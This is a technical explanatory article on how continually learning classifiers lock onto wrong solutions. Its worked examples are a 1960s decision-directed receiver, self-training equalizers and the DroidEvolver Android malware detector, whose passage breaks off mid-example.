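# How continually learning classifiers lock in early on unstable or spurious solutions

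## Concept drift, online updating and what counts as a wrong solution

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or card payments into fraudulent and legitimate. Engineers train many classifiers only once, on a fixed set of examples. A continually learning classifier keeps adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) while it is in use, because its inputs keep changing. For example, spammers reword their messages, and thieves find new ways to use stolen cards.

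Continual updating introduces a failure called lock-in, in which the classifier settles early on a wrong solution and its own updates keep it there. More data of the same kind will not correct it. From outside, a locked-in classifier looks much like a well-trained one because its parameters have stopped changing, its confidence is high and it triggers no alarms.

### Concept drift

A data stream is a sequence of inputs X, each labelled with its correct category y. At any moment, a probability distribution p(X, y) produces these inputs and labels. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) call this distribution the concept in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. Concept drift is a change in it over time. Žliobaitė (2010) points out in *Learning under Concept Drift* that random noise does not count as drift, because the source of the data stays the same.

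The distribution has two parts that can change separately, the mix of inputs, p(X), and the relation of input to label, p(y|X). A change in p(X) is called virtual drift. If a bank starts serving students, for example, it sees more small payments, but a payment with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as it was before. A change in p(y|X) is called real drift, as when a pattern of payments that used to be harmless becomes a sign of a new kind of fraud. Cerqueira and colleagues note that software can detect virtual drift without labels, while detecting real drift typically takes labelled data. A stream of unlabelled inputs is therefore less likely to reveal real drift, even though real drift more directly makes a classifier wrong.

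Researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters. Awad and Sengar (2026) say in *When Does Oversampling Help?* that virtual drift does not change the decision boundary and may need no handling. Žliobaitė sees little practical use in the distinction, because the relation between input and label itself depends on how the inputs of each class are distributed. Ignoring virtual drift is safe only if the classifier has the boundary right everywhere. A classifier that learned a rule of thumb in the region where it had examples can fail when the inputs move elsewhere, even if the true relation between input and label has not changed.

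Drift also varies in speed. In sudden drift, the new concept replaces the old one at a single moment. In gradual drift, the two coexist for a while. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams*, model this by drawing example j from the new concept with probability (j − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁) between times t₁ and t₂. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate concepts, and in recurring drift an old concept comes back. Žliobaitė illustrates sudden and gradual drift with a newspaper reader who suddenly takes an interest in New Zealand meat prices when she has to write an article about them, and gradually turns to property news as she warms to the idea of buying a flat. Because the first examples of the new concept in a gradual drift are easy to mistake for noise, as Žliobaitė notes, a learner that discards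 whatever disagrees with it will discard them.

### One update, and the size of the step

An online learner updates after each example or small batch. In the standard form, which Kumar, Borkar and Shetty (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds For Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation For Tracking Mobile Agents*, trace to Robbins and Monro, one update is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ [h(xₙ) + Mₙ₊₁].

Here xₙ is the current parameters, h(xₙ) is the direction in which an average example would push them, and Mₙ₊₁ is the noise from seeing one particular example. The step size aₙ sets how far a single observation moves the parameters. A spam filter, for example, scores a message, gets a label, works out which change to the parameters would have improved the score, and moves them a little in that direction.

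Robbins and Monro let the step size shrink, but require the steps to sum to infinity, so that the learner can still travel any distance, and the squared steps to have a finite sum, so that the noise eventually averages out. Under reasonable assumptions, the parameters then settle at a point where the average update is zero. But a learner with tiny steps cannot follow a moving target because, as Kumar and colleagues put it, the algorithm's own time scale eventually becomes slower than the target's. A learner with a constant step size can keep up, but its parameters never settle.

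If a learner is estimating an average and the true value jumps from 0 to 1 after 10,000 observations, an ordinary running mean (with steps of 1/n) covers only 9% of the distance in the next 1,000 observations and needs 10,000 to get halfway. A constant step of 0.05 covers more than 99% of the distance within 100 observations, but the estimate never stops fluctuating. Its standard deviation stays at about 16% of the noise in a single observation, compared with 1% for the running mean just before the jump.

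Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, puts the trade-off into a bound. For a constant step η and noise that is independent from round to round, the total squared error over T rounds is at most

(initial error)²/(ηκ) + ησ²T/κ + W/(η²κ²),

where κ measures how strongly the updates pull towards the target, σ² is the size of the noise and W is the sum of the target's squared movements. Raising η shrinks the first term and the third, which is the lag, and inflates the noise term in between. The step that best balances noise against lag grows with the cube root of W, so eight times as much movement calls for a step twice as large. No choice of step removes the error altogether: *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) derives a similar floor of noise plus drift beneath which tuning cannot go.

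### Where the labels come from

Online learners are usually tested on each new example before training on it, and the running share of wrong answers is called the test-then-train error. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) reserves "prequential" for versions that forget old results, though many authors use "prequential" and "test-then-train" interchangeably. Forgetting can change the measured error considerably. A classifier that errs 5% of the time for 9,000 examples and 50% of the time for the next 1,000 has an error of 9.5% overall but 50% over the last 1,000. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe two ways to forget: a sliding window, and a fading factor α that multiplies every old result at each step and gives a memory of about 1/(1 − α) examples.

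All of this assumes that the true label arrives right after the prediction, but often it doesn't. A bank may learn of a fraud weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the charge, and a clinic learns the outcome at a follow-up visit. In the meantime, the learner trains on data that may be out of date. Awad and Sengar warn that methods that generate extra examples of a rare class can reinforce the old boundary just when it should move, if those examples copy an outdated concept.

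Some labels never arrive, and the classifier's own decisions may be the reason. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose it accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 30 default, and rejects 400, of whom 300 would have repaid. Its error rate is 5% on the cases it can check but 33% over all applicants. Prati and de Faria try to correct for missing labels by weighting each unverified case by the model's own class probabilities until its label arrives. The bias of the result depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are. In their experiments, the correction recovered recall (the share of true cases of a class that the model finds) in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and other measures.

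A pseudo-label is a label that the model assigns to an example and then uses as if it were true. Updating on pseudo-labels is called self-training. For example, a filter that gives a legitimate newsletter a spam score of 0.6 labels it spam, updates towards that label, and gives the next issue a higher score. Measured against its own labels, the filter has made no error. Korycki and Krawczyk observe that learning from unlabelled data generally assumes those data come from the same stable distribution as the labelled data, an assumption that drift violates. They also observe that published gains on streams are often barely significant or unstable.

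### Stability checks, and what "wrong" means

A stability check is any test of a learner's health that uses only its own behaviour or running record. Operators rely on several such checks, and the results of each can have a harmless or a worrying explanation.

A learner's parameters may settle because it has found the answer, because its steps have become too small to matter, or because its updates cancel out at a bad point. A flat running error shows that performance is not changing, but performance may still be poor, and in the lender's case it may be poor among people who never enter the record. A silent drift alarm is weaker evidence of a good solution than it seems. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, most detectors track a measure such as the error rate and fire when it gets significantly worse, so they have no change to detect in a classifier that was wrong from its first week.

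High confidence is the model's own estimate that it is right, and self-training can raise that estimate directly. Agreement among several models is reassuring if they could have gone wrong independently, but models that learned from the same stream, or from one another's pseudo-labels, can share a mistake. The last check applies where a model's decisions shape the data it later receives. An operator refits the model on those data and stops if the current version is already the best fit, a check that the lender above could pass indefinitely.

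"Wrong" therefore needs a definition that does not depend on the learner. In what follows, a solution is wrong if it either has high error on a labelled audit or relies on a regularity that will not last. A labelled audit is a random sample of current inputs that someone has labelled independently of the classifier. As an example of the second condition, suppose one gang commits most of this month's card fraud and happens to use one model of payment terminal. A classifier that flags the terminal will do well in an audit today and badly once the gang buys new equipment.

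The second condition is harder to apply because nobody can tell from a current sample which regularities will end. Researchers have to wait, or construct test data in which the regularity fails. Using a temporary pattern is not a mistake for a learner that tracks drift, as long as its updates drop the pattern when it ends. Using it becomes a problem when the updates keep the pattern after that, or when the easy cue leaves the learner with no pressure to learn a more durable one.

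### A ball in two valleys

The parameters are like a ball in a landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge. Average updates roll the ball downhill, and noise pushes it in random directions. Each valley is a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which average updates lead to the same end point.

In *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues (2025) analyse a single parameter on a fixed loss landscape with a small constant step ε. When the noise has finite variance, a parameter that starts away from a local maximum ends up near the minimum of the basin it started in, as long as the number of steps is much larger than 1/ε and much smaller than 1/ε². For a step of 0.001, that means well over a thousand updates but well under a million. A parameter that starts very near a smooth local maximum can stay there for a long time before moving to either side.

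Over much longer periods, noise can carry the ball across. Kramers' law, a physics formula from 1940, gives the average crossing time, and *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) applies it to machine learning. The wait can be very long. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) gives a lower bound that grows like exp(C/η), where η is the step size and C is a constant. If exp(C/η) is about 150 at one step size, it is about 22,000 at half that size. Noise with occasional very large shocks shortens the wait considerably.

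An unstable solution can look settled for a time, but it has little or no stability, and the next run of noise or drift will dislodge the classifier from it. A spurious solution is wrong but strongly stable, because any update that disturbs it is followed by others that restore it. More data of the same kind will eventually expose an unstable solution, but will only entrench a spurious one. The distinction depends on how long one waits, since a classifier can hold a weakly stable wrong solution for a year and lose it in the next.

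The landscape in these papers is fixed, whereas a drifting stream changes it during training, so the theorems offer an analogy for drifting classifiers but no direct evidence about them. A second difference matters more for lock-in. In ordinary training with true labels, height in the landscape represents error on the task. When a learner trains on its own pseudo-labels, or only on the cases it accepted, its own behaviour partly determines the landscape, and the lowest point may be far from the point of lowest true error.

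### Lag, forgetting and a failure with many names

A classifier that is wrong after a drift may only be lagging. In Khodadadian's setting, the updates have exactly one resting point at any moment and always pull towards it, so the learner lags but cannot lock in. A practical test is to stop the drift and keep supplying data, since only a lagging learner will then close the gap. The test is hard to apply to the running mean from the earlier calculation, which is lagging but needs 10,000 observations to get halfway to the new value, and an operator might well give up before then. If its steps had shrunk so fast that their sum was finite, it might never have reached the new value.

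Catastrophic forgetting is nearly the opposite problem. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as new information overwriting what a model learned before. Research on continual learning has mostly tried to prevent this, while research on data streams, which developed in parallel, has mostly tried to make models adapt faster. A common protection against forgetting is to store old examples and replay them during training, but after a real drift, replaying those examples trains the model on the old concept. Ashrafee and colleagues delete the stored examples of any class that has drifted and replace them with a few current ones. On altered versions of four standard image datasets, this matched full retraining with far fewer new labels.

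Research on lock-in is spread across several fields that use different names for it. Engineers who study signal detectors call it runaway, malware researchers call it self-poisoning, and researchers in test-time adaptation (updating a deployed model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive) call it collapse. Other work describes the same problem, or a closely related one, as shortcut learning or one-sided feedback. Terms for drift also vary. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "population drift" among the alternative names for real drift alone. "Lock-in" also has an older, neutral sense in mathematics. Kamal (2010), in *On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation*, uses "lock-in probability" for the chance that a learner inside a given basin converges to that basin's end point, whether or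 not the end point is any good.

The eight cases below range from a 1969 signal detector to drift monitors from 2026. They were chosen for their different mechanisms and are not a random sample of deployed systems, so their number does not indicate how often classifiers lock in.

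## A signal detector that learns from its own decisions

The smallest learner that can lock in is a radio receiver that learns a single number. Each time, a transmitter sends one of two signals, "one" or "zero", which noise partly hides. The receiver decides which signal was sent, then adjusts itself as though that decision were correct, so engineers call it decision-directed. The mathematics of this one-number form of self-training is nearly complete.

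Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, studied a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern in noise. The machine converges to the best possible detector when a teacher supplies the right answers. If it learns from its own output instead, it converges to a different detector, but Scudder found that this one performs almost as well in any practical case. In *Short-Time Sample Robust Detection Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Davisson and Thomas (1969) found that a receiver that learns from its own decisions can "run away" to a useless state.

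### The receiver

Each observation v is +s for a "one" or −s for a "zero", plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance one. So s is the signal strength measured against the noise. Let p be the true share of ones. A receiver that knows p makes the fewest errors if it decides "one" whenever v exceeds the threshold

t(p) = (1/2s) · ln((1 − p)/p).

When ones and zeros are equally common, the best threshold is 0. When ones are rare, it rises, because a rare signal needs stronger evidence. A cautious engineer who doesn't know p can leave the threshold at 0, which at s = 1 gives an error rate of 16% whatever p is. If only 20% of the signals are ones, the best threshold would lower that to 11%.

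Davisson and Thomas wanted that improvement without having to know p. Their receiver uses an estimate q, the share of its own past decisions that were "one", and puts q into the formula for the threshold. After the nth decision, dₙ, which is 1 or 0, the update is

qₙ = qₙ₋₁ + (1/n)(dₙ − qₙ₋₁).

This is an ordinary running mean with a step size of 1/n. The engineer supplies an initial estimate and chooses how many observations, k, it counts for.

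### Where the average update stops

Write Φ for the normal distribution function and φ for the bell curve itself. With estimate q, the receiver decides "one" with probability

G(q) = p · Φ(s − t(q)) + (1 − p) · Φ(−s − t(q)).

The first term covers ones that the receiver detects, and the second covers zeros that it mistakes for ones. On average the estimate moves in proportion to G(q) − q. (Davisson and Thomas reverse the sign, writing the estimate minus the probability of deciding "one".) The estimate can therefore settle only where G(q) = q, which means the receiver decides "one" exactly as often as its estimate implies. The true p need not satisfy this condition.

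When the priors are equal (p = ½), an estimate of q = ½ puts the threshold at 0 and the two kinds of error balance, so G(½) = ½ and the correct estimate is a resting point. It is stable if the slope of G there is below 1, because a disturbance in the estimate then produces a smaller disturbance in the decisions, and the estimate returns to ½. With a slope above 1, the disturbance grows. Near q = ½, the threshold falls at a rate of 2/s as q rises, and the probability of deciding "one" rises at a rate of φ(s) as the threshold falls, so the slope is 2φ(s)/s. The resting point is therefore stable only when 2φ(s) < s, which requires s to exceed about 0.65. At that signal strength, a receiver with the correct threshold makes errors 26% of the time.

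The values 0 and 1 are also resting points, and they attract nearby estimates at every signal strength. As q approaches 0, the threshold grows like the logarithm of 1/q. The chance that Gaussian noise lifts a signal over that threshold falls faster than any power of q, so when q is close enough to 0, the receiver decides "one" less often than q implies, and the estimate falls further. Near 1, the same process pushes the estimate up toward 1.

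Above the critical strength, there must then be a boundary between 0 and ½ that marks the edge of the basin of attraction of 0. The table below gives its values, found by solving G(q) = q numerically for equal priors. The last column gives the number of consecutive "zero" decisions that move the estimate from ½ to below the boundary, counting the starting value as one observation.

| Signal strength s | Error rate with the correct threshold | Slope of G at ½ | Edge of the basin of 0 | "Zero" decisions needed to cross |
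|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0.89 | 0.091 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 0.72 | 0.011 | 46 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 0.48 | 0.00013 | about 3,800 |

The error rate is a poor guide to the danger. When s falls from 1 to 0.7, the error rate rises by only eight percentage points, but the edge moves from roughly one in 7,600 to one in 11. The edge is also closer when ones are rarer. At s = 1 with 20% ones, it is about one in 2,000, nearly four times as high as with equal priors.

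With unequal priors, even the good resting point is slightly wrong. In the same example, the estimate settles at about 0.117 instead of 0.2, because the receiver raises its threshold for 1s when they are rare, misses many of them, and so underestimates how often they occur. This raises the error rate only slightly, from 11.2% with the true p to 11.9%. Davisson and Thomas found the bias tolerable in general, and it disappears at p = ½ and as the signal gets stronger.

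### Five decisions in a row

Suppose s = 0.7, ones and zeros are equally common, and the receiver's initial estimate of ½ for the share of ones counts as one observation. The transmitter sends a "one", the noise happens to be strongly negative, and the receiver decides "zero". Its estimate drops to 1/4 and its threshold rises from 0 to 0.78. This is above 0.7, the level at which an average "one" arrives, so the receiver will now miss 53% of ones. A second "zero" decision lowers the estimate to 1/6 and raises the share of missed ones to 67%. A third raises that share to 75%, and a fourth to 81%. The fifth lowers the estimate to 1/12, below the edge, and the receiver now misses 84% of ones.

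If the threshold had stayed at 0, the probability of five "zero" decisions in a row would have been 1 in 32, or 3%. Here it is 23%, because each decision makes the next one more likely to be the same. Five "one" decisions in a row are just as likely, so nearly half of all receivers started this way give the same answer five times in a row.

A receiver that has crossed the edge can still avoid running away. The average update now points down, but the steps are still large, so a single "one" would lift the estimate back to 0.21. The receiver has about a 45% chance of never deciding "one" again, because each further "zero" raises the threshold and the probabilities of a "one" at later steps shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Overall, about 21% of receivers that start this way would give the same answer forever from the first decision on. More will run away after initially switching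 between answers.

A receiver that has run away passes the usual stability checks, because its estimate has stopped moving and its decisions agree almost perfectly with that estimate. With q = 0.01, its own formulas give an error rate below 1%, but it is actually wrong half the time. A working receiver at the same signal strength computes its error rate as 24%, so an operator who compared the two computed rates would keep the broken receiver.

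### How likely runaway is

In *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, Davisson and Schwartz (1970) proved that runaway always has a positive probability, is certain below the critical signal strength, and is quite improbable even at moderate strengths.

The first two results also follow from the general theory of urns. The receiver's estimate is like the share of white balls in an urn where each "one" decision adds a white ball and each "zero" adds a black one. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) collects the theorems for such processes, with step sizes of order 1/n and bounded noise. The share always converges to a point where the average update is zero. It has no chance of converging to an unstable point if the noise there persists, and a positive chance of converging to any stable point it can get near. Below the critical strength,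 ½ is unstable and the noise there is at its largest, so the share must converge to 0 or 1. Above the critical strength, 0, ½ and 1 are all stable, and the share has a positive chance of converging to each, however good the signal.

Davisson and Thomas bound the probabilities in the third result by comparing the receiver with a simpler one whose threshold never changes. For runaway to 0, they pick a value y between the edge and ½ and fix the simpler receiver's threshold at t(y). As long as the real receiver's estimate is above y, its threshold is lower than the fixed one, so it decides "one" more often. The simpler receiver's estimate is therefore more likely to fall to y. Because the simpler receiver's decisions are independent of one another, finding that probability is a standard random-walk problem.

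For s = 1 and equal priors, the best choice of y gives a total runaway probability of at most about 2 × 0.08ᵏ, where k is the number of observations the initial estimate counts for. This bound is 16% for k = 1 and less than one in ten billion for k = 10. At s = 0.7 the bound is much weaker, and k has to be about 90 to bring it down to 1%.

*Decision-directed decoder for a binary symmetric channel with unknown crossover probability* (Falconer, 1971) found the same dependence in a decoder that estimates how often the channel flips a bit. If the estimate drops below a critical value, it can keep falling towards zero. The paper's bound on the probability of this happening falls exponentially with the weight of the initial estimate. Giving the initial estimate more weight is therefore an easy way to guard against this, though it slows learning when that estimate is far from the truth.

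### Constant steps and eventual escape

A running mean estimates p poorly if p changes over time, as the previous section explained, so Davisson and Thomas also consider a constant step α in place of 1/n. With a constant step, any state from which the receiver could run away remains a risk indefinitely.

With s = 1 and α = 0.01, about 820 consecutive "zero" decisions take the estimate from ½ to the edge, however long the receiver has been running. With steps of 1/n, a receiver whose estimate is ½ at its thousandth decision would need nearly 3.8 million in a row. With a constant step, such a run has the same small chance in every stretch of time, so runaway eventually happens with probability one.

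Noise can carry the estimate away from the good solution near ½, but it doesn't carry it back as easily, because the noise comes from the decisions. The decisions vary most when the estimate is near ½. When it is near 0, almost all of them are "zero", so the noise fades as the estimate approaches 0.

Davisson and Thomas roughly calculate the wait for runaway by replacing the estimate with a random walk that moves up or down by 0.001 with equal probability. Starting from 0.5, the walk takes on average 490² = 240,100 decisions to reach 0.01 or 0.99, which is 50 seconds at 4,800 decisions a second. They call the approximation relatively poor because the real estimate is pulled back more strongly towards the middle, so the real wait is longer. How the wait depends on the step size matters more than this figure. With α = 0.1 instead of 0.01, 79 "zero" decisions are enough to reach the edge instead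 of 820. An engineer who raises the step size to follow drift more closely therefore also shortens the wait for runaway.

The 1969 report offers a simple remedy, which is to put barriers near 0 and 1 that the estimate cannot cross. At s = 1, a barrier at 0.01 works well because it is far above the edge, and the average update there moves the estimate back towards ½. At s = 0.7, the same barrier would be inside the bad basin, and the estimate would stay near it until noise happened to push it out. The barrier has to be above the edge, whose position depends on the signal strength and the unknown p.

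Another remedy is to stop feeding the decisions back. If the engineer knows s and knows that the noise averages zero, the mean of the raw observations is s(2p − 1), which gives p. This estimate is unbiased and cannot run away, and it would also reveal a receiver that has already run away. With s = 0.7 and equal priors, the mean of 100 raw observations lies near 0 with a standard error of 0.12, whereas it would be near −0.7 if only zeros were sent. Kazakos and Davisson (1980), in *An improved decision-directed detector*, keep the decision-directed scheme but transform the data so that the estimates of the priors become unbiased in the long run. Their method also assumes known probability densities for the observations under each hypothesis. A classifier of emails or payments has no such formula for its inputs, so neither method can easily be applied to it.

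In Stirling and Morf's *A new decision-directed algorithm for nonstationary priors* (1984), the receiver also estimates a rate from its own decisions, but the rate changes over time.

### Lock-in probability and the weight of early data

The receiver is one example of stochastic approximation, the family of noisy step-by-step updates that goes back to Robbins and Monro. The standard way to analyse such a process is to ignore the noise and let the steps become infinitely small. The update then turns into a differential equation,

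dx/dτ = h(x),

where h is the average update. For the receiver this is dq/dτ = G(q) − q. The variable τ is a clock that advances at each update by the size of the step. With steps of 1/n it reads roughly ln n, so it advances by 2.3 units between the 10th observation and the 100th, and by the same 2.3 between the 1,000th and the 10,000th.

 

A process that follows this equation ends at the resting point of whichever basin it is in. The real process also has noise, which can knock it out of the basin before it gets there. If it is inside the basin at observation n₀, the bounds on its lock-in probability depend on one quantity,

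b(n₀) = a(n₀)² + a(n₀ + 1)² + a(n₀ + 2)² + …,

the sum of all the squared step sizes still to come. It measures how much noise the future can still add. For steps of 1/n, b(n₀) is close to 1/n₀.

Yaji and Bhatnagar (2018), in *Analysis of stochastic approximation schemes with set-valued maps*, show that for large n₀ the lock-in probability is at least

1 − 2d · exp(−K/b(n₀)),

where d is the number of parameters and K is a positive constant that depends on the basin. Their steps satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. The noise must average zero given the past, and its size must stay within a fixed multiple of one plus the size of the parameters. The average update may jump abruptly from one value to another, as it does in some learners with hard thresholds.

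Kamal instead requires the average update to have a bounded rate of change, but allows arbitrarily large single shocks as long as very large ones are exponentially rare. The guarantee is then weaker, 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂/b(n₀)^¼). With steps of 1/n, waiting from observation 100 to observation 1,600 multiplies the exponent by 16 in the first bound but only by 2 in Kamal's. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation with iterate-dependent Markov noise under verifiable conditions* (2016) gives a lower bound for noise that depends on earlier noise, which is closer to a real data stream, where consecutive inputs are often similar.

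These theorems don't give a number for a particular classifier, because the constants are unknown and n₀ has to be "sufficiently large", but they do explain why early data matter so much. At the receiver's tenth decision, the total remaining noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.16, enough to move the estimate a long way. At the thousandth, that bound is about 0.016. For s = 0.7, the edge of the bad basin is then about 26 standard deviations from ½, so a receiver near ½ is very unlikely to end up there, especially since its estimate is also pulled back towards ½. A receiver deep in the bad basin at its thousandth decision is just as unlikely to leave.

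Small late steps explain only part of the lock-in. In the decision-directed receiver, early decisions also set the threshold that turns later observations into decisions, so they influence later entries in the average. A running mean of true labels lacks this feedback and weights every observation equally, so an early run of bad luck averages out.

This slows recovery even inside the good basin. Near ½, an error in the estimate shrinks on average like n^(slope − 1). Halving the error takes about four times as many observations at s = 1, but about 600 times as many at s = 0.7. In the second case, an error present at the hundredth decision would only have halved by the sixty-thousandth, so an operator could hardly tell the receiver from one that has locked in.

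### Equalizers that train themselves

The same feedback appears in devices with many more parameters. A telephone line distorts a data signal, and a modem corrects the distortion with an equalizer, a filter that combines successive samples of the signal using adjustable weights. Normally the transmitter first sends a training sequence that the receiver knows in advance. According to *Analysis of Decision-Directed Equalizer Convergence* (1980), a Bell Labs paper, this was not always practical in the data networks of the time. The natural substitute was to treat the equalizer's own decisions as the known data, but those decisions may be unreliable at the start, so the weights may not converge to their correct settings.

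*Convergence analysis of self-adaptive equalizers* (Macchi and Eweda, 1984) examines when an equalizer that learns from its own decisions converges to a good solution. If the line has no noise and a perfect equalizer exists, the algorithm converges to it if the "eye" is open at the start, meaning that the distortion is mild enough for the initial decisions to be right. If the eye is closed, the weights may converge to other points, each with its own basin of attraction, and some of these have a poor error rate. With noise, the end points differ from those of an equalizer trained on known data, and the difference grows with the noise. The receiver's estimate of p is biased in a similar way. The paper also shows that the usual decision-feedback algorithms are stable after a proper learning period.

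*Decision feedback* equalizers also use past decisions to cancel the remains of earlier symbols, so one wrong decision can cause more. *Blind adaptation of decision feedback equalizers* (1993) describes how such a device gets stuck in a bad local minimum and concludes that good initialization is important.

Adding parameters does not remove all of these minima. *On the Convergence of Blind Channel Equalization*, a University of Maryland report, distinguishes two kinds. The first exists only because a real filter has finite length, and every algorithm that works without training data has minima of this kind. The second comes from the quantity that the algorithm minimises and remains even if the filter is infinitely long. The decision-directed equalizer has minima of the second kind. It reduces the distance between its output and the nearest valid symbol, which rewards decisive output whether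 or not the symbol is correct. Entropy minimization, the rule behind the image classifiers discussed later, rewards confidence in a similar way. Godard's algorithms have no minima of the second kind. They steer the output towards a known statistical property of the transmitted signal instead of towards the equalizer's own decisions.

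## An Android malware detector that labels its own training data

Android phones can run apps from outside the official store, which makes it easy to spread malware, such as apps that record calls or defeat a banking app's login checks. A classifier can screen new apps, but malware keeps changing, and true labels arrive slowly because automated tests have long queues and few people can analyse apps by hand.

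Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) presented *DroidEvolver*, a detector that needs true labels only at the start. After that, it labels new apps itself and trains on some of those labels. The decision-directed receiver ran away because it also learned from its own decisions, but it learned only one number, while DroidEvolver learns a weight for each of tens of thousands of features.

### How DroidEvolver updates itself

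A doctoral dissertation by Xu (2018), *Advanced malware detection for android platform*, describes an earlier version in detail. The program lists the API calls in an app's code, which are the requests the app can make to the Android system. Each API call is a feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it doesn't. A linear model gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present. The model labels the app malware if the total is positive and benign otherwise.

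DroidEvolver keeps a pool of five linear models that start from the same labelled apps but update their weights by different rules. The rules Xu lists include one that corrects each mistake while changing the weights as little as possible and another that copes especially well with wrong labels. Xu expected the models to become outdated at different times, so that those still working could correct the others.

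When a new app arrives, each model compares it with a buffer of 500 earlier apps. The model computes, roughly, what share of the buffered apps it puts in the same class lie closer to its decision boundary than the new app does. A share of 0.5 means the new app's score is typical of its class. If the share is below 0.3 or above 0.7, DroidEvolver marks the model as "ageing" for that app.

The remaining models take a weighted vote, which both classifies the app and sets its pseudo-label. Each ageing model then adds any new API calls to its features and trains on the app with that pseudo-label. If all the models are ageing, they all vote and DroidEvolver updates none of them. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an ageing model as one that deviates from the ensemble, but under Xu's test a model can count as ageing even when it agrees with all the others.

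The test measures whether a score is typical, not whether the verdict is right. Malware that closely imitates ordinary benign apps gets a typical benign score and triggers no update. Xu examined one model on apps from 2012 and found that most of its correct verdicts fell within the accepted range, while its wrong ones tended to fall outside. That is good evidence for the first year, but the buffer of apps used for comparison changes afterwards. DroidEvolver replaces a random app in the buffer whenever a new one arrives, so after 2,000 arrivals only about nine of the original 500 remain. Each model also sorts the buffer into malware and benign apps by its own verdicts, so its mistakes affect what counts as typical.

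The list of features changed even more, growing from 14,327 API calls in 2011 to about 52,000 in 2016. By then, nearly three-quarters of the features had joined the list after the last true label, so their weights came entirely from pseudo-labels.

### Five years without new labels

Xu and colleagues trained DroidEvolver on 6,286 apps from 2011 and tested it on 57,539 apps from the following five years. They measured performance by the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of malware verdicts that are right) and recall. They report an F-measure of 95.27%, declining by 1.06% a year on average. The F-measure after five years would be 90.0% if the decline is in percentage points and 90.3% if it is relative, so the distinction matters little. The dissertation reports that accuracy declines by "1.68%" a year, and its yearly results show that this means percentage points.

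Averaging those yearly results also hides large differences between them. The table gives DroidEvolver's accuracy in per cent, by the last year for which it had true labels.

| Labels up to | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 91.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 86.9 |
| 2012 | | 86.1 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 87.8 |
| 2013 | | | 92.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| 2014 | | | | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| 2015 | | | | | 91.7 |

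When DroidEvolver had labels only from 2011, its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 79.5% in three years and then recovered by more than seven points. Xu credits the recovery to the self-updating. The table gives this some support, because the version with labels up to 2013 did slightly worse in 2016 than in 2014, so the later apps were probably not just easier. On these data, DroidEvolver made more errors for a while but did not lock them in.

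Pseudo-labels were still a poor substitute for true ones. In 2014, the detector with labels up to 2013 scored 12 points higher than the one with labels up to 2012. The amount of training data does not explain the difference, because adding the 2012 labels raised the 2014 result by less than one point.

Xu mainly compared DroidEvolver with MaMaDroid, a detector that needs true labels to update. MaMaDroid's accuracy fell to 58% by 2016. In the 2019 paper, DroidEvolver's F-measure in the fifth year is 10.21 times MaMaDroid's, which puts MaMaDroid's below 10%. MaMaDroid had clearly stopped working, but the two detectors use different features and learning algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of self-labelling.

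### The share of malware and self-poisoning

Published results for malware detectors are often too optimistic. *TESSERACT* (2024) attributes this to temporal bias, from splitting the data wrongly in time, and spatial bias, from test data unlike those in real use. DroidEvolver's data were 51% malware, whereas most apps in circulation are benign. Xu also kept an app as benign only if no antivirus scanner flagged it, and as malware only if at least 15 of 63 did. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out apps flagged by 1 to 14 scanners, which are probably the hardest to classify.

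The share of malware among the apps affects both DroidEvolver's F-measure and the quality of its pseudo-labels. In 2012, DroidEvolver detected 87.5% of malware and wrongly flagged 5.5% of benign apps. If half of all apps are malware, 94% of its malware verdicts are right and its F-measure is 91%. If only 10% are malware, at the same detection and false-alarm rates, its F-measure is 74% and 36% of its malware verdicts are wrong. A model that trains on those verdicts would learn from a "malware" class in which more than a third of the apps are benign.

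Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, repeated the evaluation after removing such biases. DroidEvolver's performance soon began to fall, which they describe as the model poisoning itself. They traced the problem to flaws in how DroidEvolver generates pseudo-labels and uses them for updates. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, cite the unrealistic ratio of benign apps to malware as one of the removed biases, and describe the resulting drop as sudden and severe. They attribute the drop to self-poisoning and to confirmation bias, in which self-training strengthens a model's existing errors.

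A single update shows how a pseudo-label can damage a model that was right. Suppose a model gives a weight of +2 to the call for sending text messages, +1 to the call for reading contacts and −1 to a call typical of advertising. A new piece of malware makes all three calls, plus one that the model has never seen and that has weight 0. The weights add up to +2, so the model correctly labels it malware. But DroidEvolver has marked this model as ageing, and the other models vote "benign".

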